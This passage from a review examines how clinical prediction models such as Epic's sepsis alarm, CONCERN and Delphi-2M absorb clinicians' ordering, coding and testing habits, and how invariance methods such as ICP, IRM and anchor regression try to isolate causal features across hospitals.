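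Only part of the 0.89 comes from clinicians' actions. The network also received the patient's age and whether the admission was an emergency, and the researchers report that simpler models without charges captured most of the signal. The actions also partly reflect physiology, because doctors order troponin for people with chest pain. The study shows that charge codes are enough for a fairly good prediction, but it only suggests that models with the full record rely on the same information.

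A further experiment tested whether the meaning of a clinician's action depends on the patient. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes in 2018 better than a model trained on all patients. This fits the idea that models rely on clinicians' behaviour, since the absence of a standard heart drug is informative after a heart attack but not after a hip fracture. But heart attack patients also differ biologically from other patients, which could give a specialized model the same advantage.

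### A sepsis alarm before doctors act

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model is a logistic regression that repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100 during a hospital stay. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection.

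Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time and moved the cut-off earlier in two steps. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that staff suspected sepsis.

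| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who got sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it measures recognition rather than prediction. The middle row shows the usual way of testing such models. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers excluded scores from after those orders, the model did no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The term is reasonable for a model meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, although the orders would be available to a model running in real time.

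*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* found a similar gap between suspicion and the formal criteria. The 153 clinicians surveyed read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis.

The Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may only partly reflect losing information about doctors' suspicions, because the earlier cut-off also left it with less data. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on file at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having to predict earlier hurt both models equally, it explains about 0.09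 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, leaving only 0.06 as evidence that the model relies on orders. This estimate is rough because the models differ in other ways and nursing scores are themselves part of the care process.

The scoring rule may also have lowered the AUROC. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours. A longer stay gives more chances for a high score, which would raise the scores of patients without sepsis and could explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5.

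The AUROC dropped to 0.53 before blood cultures were ordered, but only to 0.61 before fluids were ordered. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection but give fluids for many reasons, so this difference supports the idea that the model was picking up doctors' suspicion of infection. These results don't directly concern diagnosis codes. The study is good evidence that the alarm came too late to be useful, but weaker evidence about which inputs the model depended on.

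The alarm also came late at other hospitals. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, report that clinicians ordered antibiotics or a culture a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the more accurate thresholds of 8 to 10. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, measured a median warning time of zero minutes at two county emergency departments with 145,885 visits in 2023. One would expect this timing if the model responds to doctors' orders, but also if it responds only once symptoms are severe.

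Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, that other organizations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Such benefits would not contradict the Michigan result, because an alert can speed up treatment even when someone on the team already suspects sepsis.

### The rebuilt sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems after each had installed the new version. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first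 order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. At Michigan it was still 0.80, and the new version also outperformed the old one on the same patients.

This is strong evidence that the new version does not depend on those three orders. It is weaker evidence that the model detects sepsis independently of doctors, because the researchers' version of Sepsis-3 requires both a culture and repeated antibiotics. A patient whom nobody treated for infection counted as free of sepsis, so the model may partly predict which patients doctors will later suspect of having an infection. Doctors also saw the model's alerts, which could have prompted some of the orders that made a patient count as a case, although the sepsis rate did not change after installation. The researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available,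 and these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently at a Massachusetts health system to avoid the effect of alerts. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across 198,494 visits. Removing scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, but keeping only scores from before the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. In their discussion, however, they report no significant degradation under any definition of sepsis.

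The AUROC may have dropped to 0.75 for a reason other than the model relying on lactate orders. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 when averaged over all thresholds. A model that had lost its main source of information would normally get worse on both measures. Both changes would make sense if the lactate analysis covered a narrower and sicker group, in which sepsis is more common and harder to distinguish from other serious illness. The model's AUROC was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, with no restriction on orders. The paper does not give enough detail about the lactate analysis to decide between these explanations.

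The new version still uses diagnoses, drugs, procedures and past use of care as inputs. Deleting data recorded after a culture or an antibiotic leaves earlier traces of the care process, including old diagnosis codes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the new version in 31,951 stays and found an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Accuracy before and after suspicion can therefore be compared meaningfully only if the scoring method stays the same.

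### Counting blood tests in cancer patients

In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the pattern of testing improves a model's predictions. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. The network uses 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 diagnoses will newly appear in a patient's record within about two years.

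The researchers designed the network's inputs to hide what doctors suspected. They used only 39 routine tests, averaged repeats from the same day and filled in every missing value with an estimate, so the inputs don't show which tests a doctor ordered on a given day. The inputs still show how many days had a blood test and how far apart those days were.

To measure how predictive that remaining information is, they trained another model on only the number of measurements and the time they spanned. Its average AUROC was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full network. Since chance is 0.5, this model achieved 64% of the full network's improvement over chance (0.149 out of 0.234). Sicker patients have both more tests and worse results, so the two kinds of information overlap, and a network that ignored the counts could still reach 0.734. The 64% therefore can't be read as the share of the network's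 accuracy that comes from testing patterns.

A control on the trained network gave a different result. The researchers shuffled the channels, so that sodium values might enter through the creatinine channel, and left the amount of testing unchanged. The AUROC fell to 0.57, from which they conclude that the network relies on the identity and values of the tests rather than on clinicians' ordering of them. The network clearly depends on the values, but values in the wrong channels can also distort its predictions, which is probably why it did worse than the counts-only model. The result therefore does not rule out a contribution from the counts. A cleaner check would keep the values fixed and change only the number and spacing of the test days.

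Because some blood tests may already have been part of the work-up for the diagnosis, Lübberstedt and colleagues also excluded every diagnosis recorded within 90 days of the last blood test in the input. The AUROC for death barely changed (0.697 to 0.696), but the AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Part of that fall has another cause, because the exclusion also removed patients who had a further infection later, and they made up 30% of the excluded infection cases. The network's inputs include no diagnosis codes, so the study cannot show that it relies on them, although nearly all of the outcomes it predicts are codes.

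### Models pretrained on health records

Pretrained models learn general patterns from a large collection of records before they are used for a particular task. Few developers of these models have looked for artefacts of the data source, but Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) did so for Delphi-2M, which they present in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Each person's history is a sequence of ICD codes with the age at first diagnosis, plus sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The model predicts the next code and when it will occur, much as a language model predicts the next word.

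UK Biobank assembled the diagnoses from questionnaires, general practitioners, hospitals and registries, but not every source was available for every participant. If two people are equally healthy but only one has linked hospital records, a disease that only hospitals record can appear only in that person's history. The model's inputs do not list each person's sources, but the model can infer them from the codes. A code that usually comes from a hospital indicates that the person has linked hospital records, so it raises the predicted rate of every other hospital diagnosis.

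The developers found that, for diseases recorded only in hospitals, the predicted rates were on average ten times as high in people who had other hospital records. For septicaemia (blood poisoning), which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the rates were eight times as high. The developers also estimated how much each earlier code contributed to a prediction and found that codes had more influence on later codes from the same source. They conclude that the model exploited patterns of missing data specific to UK Biobank.

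The study shows that the predictions depend on codes, as expected for a model with few other inputs. It is unclear how much of the tenfold difference is an artefact, because people with hospital records are sicker on average and a hospital stay can itself lead to septicaemia. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that some of the associations may reflect real disease. Their comparison is close to the test of changing an institutional detail, but it compares different people instead of altering one person's record, since the data source is not an input that can be changed. Retraining the model on participants with complete records from every source would be more informative.

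Recruitment created another artefact. People had to be alive to join UK Biobank, and most were aged 40 to 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Mortality therefore appears to jump when a person joins, and the developers warn that an analysis can wrongly attribute the jump to whatever staff recorded at the time.

There is less evidence about models trained on larger collections. Zheng argues that pretraining on raw records can build ordering and billing habits into a model, and that every later use of the model inherits them. This is plausible given what happened with Delphi-2M, but Zheng offers no experiment to support it. Zheng also cites a review of 84 pretrained record models, which found that most developers had evaluated them on tasks with little bearing on their usefulness to health systems. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) recommends that such models explicitly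 represent how tests are ordered and timed, whereas the Munich group tried to hide this process.

### When accuracy falls somewhere else

Delphi-2M also shows why transfer to another site is a poor test for artefacts. Its developers applied it unchanged to 1.93 million people in Danish registers, where its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a later period of the British data. They take this as a sign that many of the learned patterns are real. But AUROC measures only ranking, so it would stay the same even if the model predicted a rate of septicaemia eight times too high for every Dane.

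Conversely, accuracy can fall even when a model does not rely on the care process. When Lübberstedt and colleagues tested their network on the Boston database MIMIC-IV, the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections, but only from 0.74 to 0.69 for kidney disease. They point to differences between German and American coding rules and payment incentives, which change the outcome labels even if the blood values mean the same thing. The Boston patients were also acutely ill, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations.

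*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found a similar pattern across hospitals. The match between predicted and observed risk changed for delirium and sepsis, which the researchers identified from discharge codes, but not for acute kidney injury, which they identified from laboratory values. They suspect that changes in coding caused this but did not analyse the cause in depth, and three outcomes are too few to rule out explanations based on other differences between the diseases.

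Every health system tuned the new Epic model on its own records, but its accuracy still varied between sites, with an AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.82 at Michigan. Patterns learned at other hospitals probably don't explain most of that gap. Wong and colleagues think that sepsis is easier to predict when patients already have it on arrival, and 60% of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's.

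## When does relying on the care process do harm, and when is it useful?

A nurse who thinks a patient looks worse than an hour ago will often come back sooner to check. The patient's pallor or slight confusion may never enter the record as a number, but the extra check leaves a time stamp. A model that uses the time stamp is relying on the care process, but it is also using information about the patient that the vital signs may not show until later. Deleting all such features would make the model less dependent on local habits, but it would also remove that information.

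### An alarm built on nurses' behaviour

The CONCERN Early Warning System uses this information deliberately. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which explains the reasoning behind the system, argues that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before the patient's physiology changes. Nurses write their concerns in the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at those comments. With a paper chart, a nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a worrying value in red, but electronic records have nothing as visible.

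CONCERN searches nurses' documentation for signs of worry, such as more frequent assessments and measurements at unusual hours. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red score, visible to both doctors and nurses. Casey (2025) reports in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* that the developers had a separate model for every hour of the day. Using hourly models makes sense because the hour of a blood count was so informative in the Boston data.

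Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the system in a year-long cluster-randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They randomly assigned whole hospital units, not individual patients, to CONCERN or usual care. The trial covered 74 units in two American health systems and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. Casey reports a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, along with a 24.9% higher rate of unplanned transfer to intensive care.

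At least one of these figures is out of date, because the researchers published a correction in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio for length of stay as 0.96 (95% interval 0.93 to 0.99), so stays were about 4% shorter, not 11%. The paper still describes a lower risk of death but gives no corrected number for it, so the size of the main benefit is uncertain. David Albers, one of the developers, told Casey that 12% more people left the hospital alive. This probably means that patients went home alive at a faster rate, which is largely the same finding as the shorter stays. Survival can't have risen by 12%, since about 99% of patients survived under usual care.

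Casey presents the rise in unplanned transfers to intensive care as a sign that staff acted in time. This is plausible given that deaths fell, but the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed fewer such transfers among its aims.

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it cannot show whether nurses' behaviour is a better input than vital signs. It is also only one trial, and the wider evidence on predictive alarms is weak. Yin and colleagues pooled randomized trials of predictive models outside intensive care and found an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so the effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. That estimate does not include CONCERN, which also ran in intensive care units.

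Still, the trial suggests that such models can be useful even when they only repeat what some staff already suspect. Repeating a suspicion adds little when the alarm goes to the person who had it, as when the first Epic sepsis model alerted doctors who had already ordered a blood culture. But CONCERN passes a nurse's suspicion on to doctors, who spend less time at the bedside and may not know about it. The approach works only as long as nurses keep forming their own judgements. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system would not work without them. If nurses came to trust a green score and checked those patients less, the model would lose the information it depends on. A red score could also reinforce itself by prompting extra checks that the model then counts as further concern.

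### Gaps as predictors

The absence of a measurement can be informative too. A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a value is absent. The alternative is imputation, which fills the gap with an estimate and hides that the value was missing. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, using records from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. The data covered 30,862 periods in 2012 and 2013 during which a patient had a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein. A bloodstream infection followed in 970 of them (3.1%). Each day, the models used 21 features to estimate the risk of an infection in the next seven days.

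The simplest imputation method replaced each missing number with the median of the recorded ones, while more elaborate methods, such as regression, predicted it from the patient's other data. The indicator model, which put a fixed value in each gap and flagged it, reached a mean AUROC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for the median and 0.768 for regression. It also scored best for the overall accuracy of its probabilities on every day from 0 to 14. Results for calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, were mixed. On most days between day 5 and day 12, median imputation came closest to predicting the true number of infections. Adding indicators improved every elaborate method, but the best combination reached an AUROC of only 0.783.

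The advantage over the median is small, about six more correctly ranked pairs of patients per thousand. The test also favoured the indicators, because the researchers repeatedly split one hospital's records at random into training and test sets, so the gaps in the records had the same causes in both.

Gao and colleagues warn that those reasons may change. A nurse who finds nothing wrong on a routine check may record nothing, so a gap suggests a healthy patient. If the hospital's performance reviews required nurses to tick a box for every check, the gaps would disappear, along with the information they provide. Such a rule could also weaken CONCERN. One of the 21 features was an order for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and doctors at the hospital rarely ordered it after 2017. The researchers recommend updating such models over time, but only after working out whether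 and how the causes of the pattern have changed.

A model that has learned to treat missing tests as a sign of good health will underestimate risk for sick people who go untested because they have poor access to care.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Predictions can change the care they were based on. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm a group of patients when doctors act on it and still rank patients well by risk afterwards. Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients, A and B, and 60% of group A and 20% of group B die despite treatment. A model learns to predict these death rates correctly. The table shows the results of two ways doctors might then respond to group A's high risk.

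| | Deaths in group A | Deaths in group B | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone gets standard treatment | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |
| Doctors judge group A hopeless and withhold treatment | 90% | 20% | 0.85 |
| Doctors give group A extra care, which works | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |

Withholding treatment kills another 30 of every 100 patients in group A, and the model's AUROC rises because the groups' death rates now differ more. When the extra care works, the AUROC falls to chance level. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would keep the model when it does harm and withdraw it when it helps.

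A calibration check shows that something has changed, since the predicted 60% is wrong in both cases, but not whether the change was good. Retraining, the usual fix, can make matters worse. A model retrained after doctors withheld treatment would predict 90% mortality for group A, giving doctors even more reason to withhold it. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has not changed the outcomes. This is a little too strong as practical advice. If a model helped doctors spare patients a burdensome treatment that has no effect on survival, mortality would stay the same but the patients would benefit.

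Removing care-process features does not prevent this harm, because the loop comes from acting on the prediction. The same loop would occur if groups A and B differed in age or in a blood value.

The opposite error occurs when treatment makes high-risk patients look low-risk, as in the asthma case. If doctors had acted on that prediction, monitoring would have shown it was wrong, but only after more patients had died.

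### Low spending mistaken for good health

The best-known case of harm to under-served patients comes from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra support. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race as an input, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

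Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score, above which the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The cause was lower spending on Black patients. They cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that choosing equally sick patients regardless of race would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

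The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an insurer could have used it to set a budget. The error was using it to measure need. Shahin and colleagues describe the general problem as measuring need with a proxy shaped by unequal access. Deleting inputs would not have solved the problem because the care process affected the outcome being predicted. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

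### The same feature for different purposes

Whether to remove a care-process feature therefore depends on what the model is for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 hospital patients have normal vital signs. Nurses make extra checks on 500 of them, and 40 of these patients (8%) later deteriorate. Of the other 9,500, 38 (0.4%) deteriorate.

A model meant to rank patients at this hospital while care stays the same should keep the extra checks as a feature. The 5% of patients who get them account for just over half of all deteriorations. Without this feature, every patient would get the same predicted risk of 0.78%, because all of them have normal vital signs. That prediction would be correct on average but useless for deciding whom to see first.

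Another hospital might have identical patients but give all of them the extra checks. There, a model with the feature would predict a risk of 8% for every patient, about ten times the true risk, while a model without it would correctly predict 0.78%. Removing the feature is safer if the model will be used at hospitals whose practices are unknown. A hospital with enough records of its own could instead refit the model, which would then learn that the checks don't help predict risk there.

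Choosing a treatment requires the risk under each option rather than the risk under present care. A doctor considering a transfer to intensive care, for example, needs to compare P(deterioration | features, do(transfer)) with P(deterioration | features, do(no transfer)). Treating the extra checks as a cause of deterioration would wrongly suggest that stopping them cuts the risk from 8% to 0.4%.

But deleting nurses' extra checks from the analysis could also be a mistake. Nurses make extra checks on patients who look ill in ways the record does not otherwise capture, and doctors are more likely to transfer these patients. The checks are therefore a proxy for an unrecorded confounder. Comparing transferred and other patients within the group that had extra checks removes some of the confounding by indication, provided the checks came before the decision to transfer. A feature that makes a model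 less reliable at a new hospital can therefore still improve an estimate of a treatment's effect.

A researcher may want to learn biology from the records, such as how lactate levels relate to organ failure. How often nurses check on a patient is not part of that mechanism, and using it as a predictor can hide some of the relationship, because nurses check more often on patients whose organs are starting to fail. Even without this predictor, the data reflect more than physiology, because clinicians chose whose lactate to measure.

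## How is comparing hospitals supposed to reveal causal features?

In the last example, nurses' extra checks predicted deterioration at one hospital but not at another, where every patient got them. A developer with records from both hospitals could have seen the association change without knowing anything about nursing. Several methods use such changes to look for causes. They compare environments, usually hospitals, and search for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them, a property called invariance.

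If an infection of a given severity damages the organs in the same way everywhere, equally ill patients will face the same risk even at hospitals that differ in whom they admit, what they measure and how they code. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) give the general principle behind these methods, which is that the distribution of the outcome, given all its direct causes (the variables with arrows straight to it in the causal graph), stays the same under any change that does not alter the outcome's own mechanism. The distribution may not stay the same given a set of variables that omits a direct cause or includes an effect of the outcome.

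### A regression at two hospitals

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with three variables. In a clinical version, X1 is the severity of a patient's illness at admission, Y is the organ damage three days later, and X2 is a severity code that a coder assigns after discharge. Each is a deviation from the average:

- X1 varies at random with variance s;
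- Y = X1 + noise of variance s;
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 1.

The value of s is 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B, where patients are more varied and less predictable. Severity causes the damage, which in turn leads to the code, but the developer may not know this because records often don't show when a doctor made a diagnosis.

A regression on both features combines two estimates of Y. Severity differs from Y by noise of variance s, and the code differs from Y by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its noise variance, which gives weights of 1/(s + 1) for severity and s/(s + 1) for the code.

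| Features in the regression | Weights at hospital A (s = 1) | Weights at hospital B (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 1 | 1 |
| Code alone | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Severity and code | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Only the regression on severity alone has the same weight at both hospitals, and that weight is the true causal effect. But including the code reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5 at hospital A and from 4 to 0.8 at hospital B. Ordinary training on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals therefore gives the code a weight of about 0.71 and severity a weight of about 0.29.

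Suppose hospital C has the same kind of patients as hospital A, but its coders record everyone as three points sicker, as a thorough Medicare Advantage insurer might. The pooled model's error there is 5.2, while the model that uses severity alone still has an error of 1. If hospital C coded like the other two, the pooled model would have the lower error, 0.59.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned the principle into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). The basic version assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and that the noise is independent of the causes and has the same distribution at every hospital. It works as follows:

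1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test the hypothesis that a single regression on those features fits all the hospitals, with the same weights and the same distribution of errors. Reject the set if the p-value is below a threshold α, such as 0.05.
3. Return the features that belong to every set that passed.

One version of the test leaves out each hospital in turn, fits the regression to the others and checks whether its errors at the omitted hospital are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance at each hospital.

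With probability at least 1 − α, every feature ICP returns is a direct cause. The true set of direct causes satisfies the hypothesis, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. If the true set passes, ICP returns only features in that set, because a returned feature must belong to every set that passed. ICP may still miss some or all of the direct causes.

In the example above, ICP finds none. Severity has the same weight at both hospitals, but its errors have variance 1 at one and 4 at the other, so the test rejects severity along with every other set. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching error distributions is unsuitable here for this reason. ICP does work if the noise in Y has variance 1 at both hospitals and only the variance of severity differs (1 and 4):

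| Set | Weights at A | Weights at B | Error variance at A and B | Result with enough patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 and 5 | rejected |
| Severity | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | passes |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | rejected |
| Severity and code | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | passes |

ICP returns severity because it is the only feature in both sets that pass. The set with the code passes because the two hospitals code in the same way. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that if environments differ enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no direct or indirect effect of the outcome. The smallest such set then contains only the direct causes.

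Environments must not depend on the outcome. Developers can usually group patients by year of admission, but not by whether they later moved to intensive care, because deterioration leads to the move.

In simulations of 100 kinds of causal system, ICP kept its error rate at or below the guaranteed 5%, while every competing method included false causes at least 40% of the time in some settings. But ICP is conservative, and it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

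The number of feature sets is another obstacle, since the 46 features of the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets or first screening out features that don't help prediction. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant predictor is NP-hard in linear models, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and one is unlikely to exist.

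### Invariant risk minimization

ICP looks for causes among the recorded features. In clinical notes or thousands of overlapping codes, the cause may be something like failing kidneys, which many entries reflect and no single entry measures. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, therefore searches for an invariant representation. A representation is the list of numbers into which a model compresses a record before it predicts. IRM solves this problem:

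minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimize Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) at every hospital e.

Here Φ turns the record into a representation, w turns the representation into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average error at hospital e. In the first two-hospital example, a Φ that keeps only severity meets the condition because w = 1 is best at both hospitals, but a Φ that keeps both features does not, because the best weights differ between the hospitals. Unlike ICP, IRM allows the noise in the outcome to vary between hospitals.

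This problem is hard to solve because every candidate Φ requires a separate optimization at each hospital. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ.

Now Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number multiplying it. If multiplying all predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error at a hospital, the slope of that hospital's error with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty is positive. λ determines how much accuracy the model loses in exchange for invariance.

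For the pooled regression with weights 0.29 and 0.71, the best multiplier is 0.85 at hospital A and 1.05 at hospital B. The slopes are 0.61 and −0.61, so the regression pays a penalty at both. More generally, a predictor aX1 + bX2 has zero slope when

s × (c² + b² − c − b) + b² = 0, with c = a + b.

This can hold at two different values of s only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The only unpenalized linear predictors are therefore severity alone and a prediction of zero for everyone. Severity has the smaller error, so two hospitals are enough in this example for IRMv1 to select it as λ grows.

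Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on classifying images of handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9), with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The colour of a digit matches its label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A model that uses colour is right 85% of the time on average in training but only 10% of the time in the test, while a model that uses shape is right 75% of the time in both.

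### Anchor regression

ICP and IRM aim for predictors that still work at hospitals very different from the training hospitals, which costs accuracy when the differences are small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, let the developer choose a compromise. Their method uses an anchor, which is a variable such as the hospital that produces differences in the data and that none of the other variables influences. It splits each patient's prediction error into the hospital's average error and the patient's deviation from that average, then minimizes

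mean of (deviation)² + γ × mean of (hospital's average error)².

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes models whose predictions are systematically too high or too low at some hospitals. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, the method minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the training data and in the same directions. With γ = 4, it protects against differences about twice as large as those between the training hospitals.

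In their example, an unrecorded variable, which could be frailty, raises both a feature and the outcome. The feature's true effect is 1, but least squares gives it a weight of 1.67 because it also picks up the influence of frailty. With γ = 5 the weight is 1.29, and as γ grows it approaches 1. These are the errors at a new hospital where the feature is shifted by a fixed amount:

| Weight | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
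|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (least squares) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 1.29 (anchor regression, γ = 5) | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 (true effect) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The method allows for unrecorded confounders and for a direct effect of the hospital on the outcome, but in those cases its weights are not causal effects. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) notes that neither IRM nor anchor regression is guaranteed to recover direct causes.

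### Clinical cases that break the assumptions

Two hospitals in the same city may have similar patients and follow the same guidelines. If they differ only in coding, the outcome has the same distribution at both, so the empty set passes ICP's test and ICP returns nothing. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that environments with little relevant variation leave many sets unrejected, so their intersection is small or empty, but that ICP still controls false inclusions. How the hospitals differ matters more than how many there are. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear systems with normally distributed noise, two environments are enough if the second randomly disturbs every variable except the outcome.

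An unmeasured confounder can also make a comparison of very different hospitals fail. Suppose that 20% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B are frail, but frailty is not in the record. At both hospitals, 20% of frail patients and 5% of other patients die, and 60% of frail patients and 10% of others have a code for a previous fall. Among patients with the code, 14% die at hospital A and 18% at hospital B. With enough patients, ICP would reject both the fall code and the empty set, and return no features.

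*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) points out that such hidden variables break the invariance that ICP's error guarantee depends on. Peters and colleagues offer a weaker test for confounders that have the same distribution in every environment, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of features. The test would not help here, because frailty is more common at hospital B. Even knowing the true causal effects may not help prediction in such cases. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the hidden confounder shifts and the true effect predicts worse than least squares for shifts of any size.

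*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) also considers hidden mediators. In the asthma example, intensive care was a hidden mediator, and asthmatics' mortality depended on how many of them the hospital sent to intensive care. An invariance test would reject asthma as a feature, even though asthma raises the risk of death at every hospital among patients who receive the same care.

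A treatment policy can also change the outcome mechanism for everyone. If one hospital adopts a sepsis protocol that halves mortality at every level of severity, the relation between severity and death will differ between that hospital and the others. ICP assumes that no such change occurs, and IRM assumes that the expected outcome given its causes stays the same. If the mechanism has changed in at most V environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set of features whose relation to the outcome holds in all but V of them. A developer would have to know V, and this relaxation cannot help if every hospital treats patients differently.

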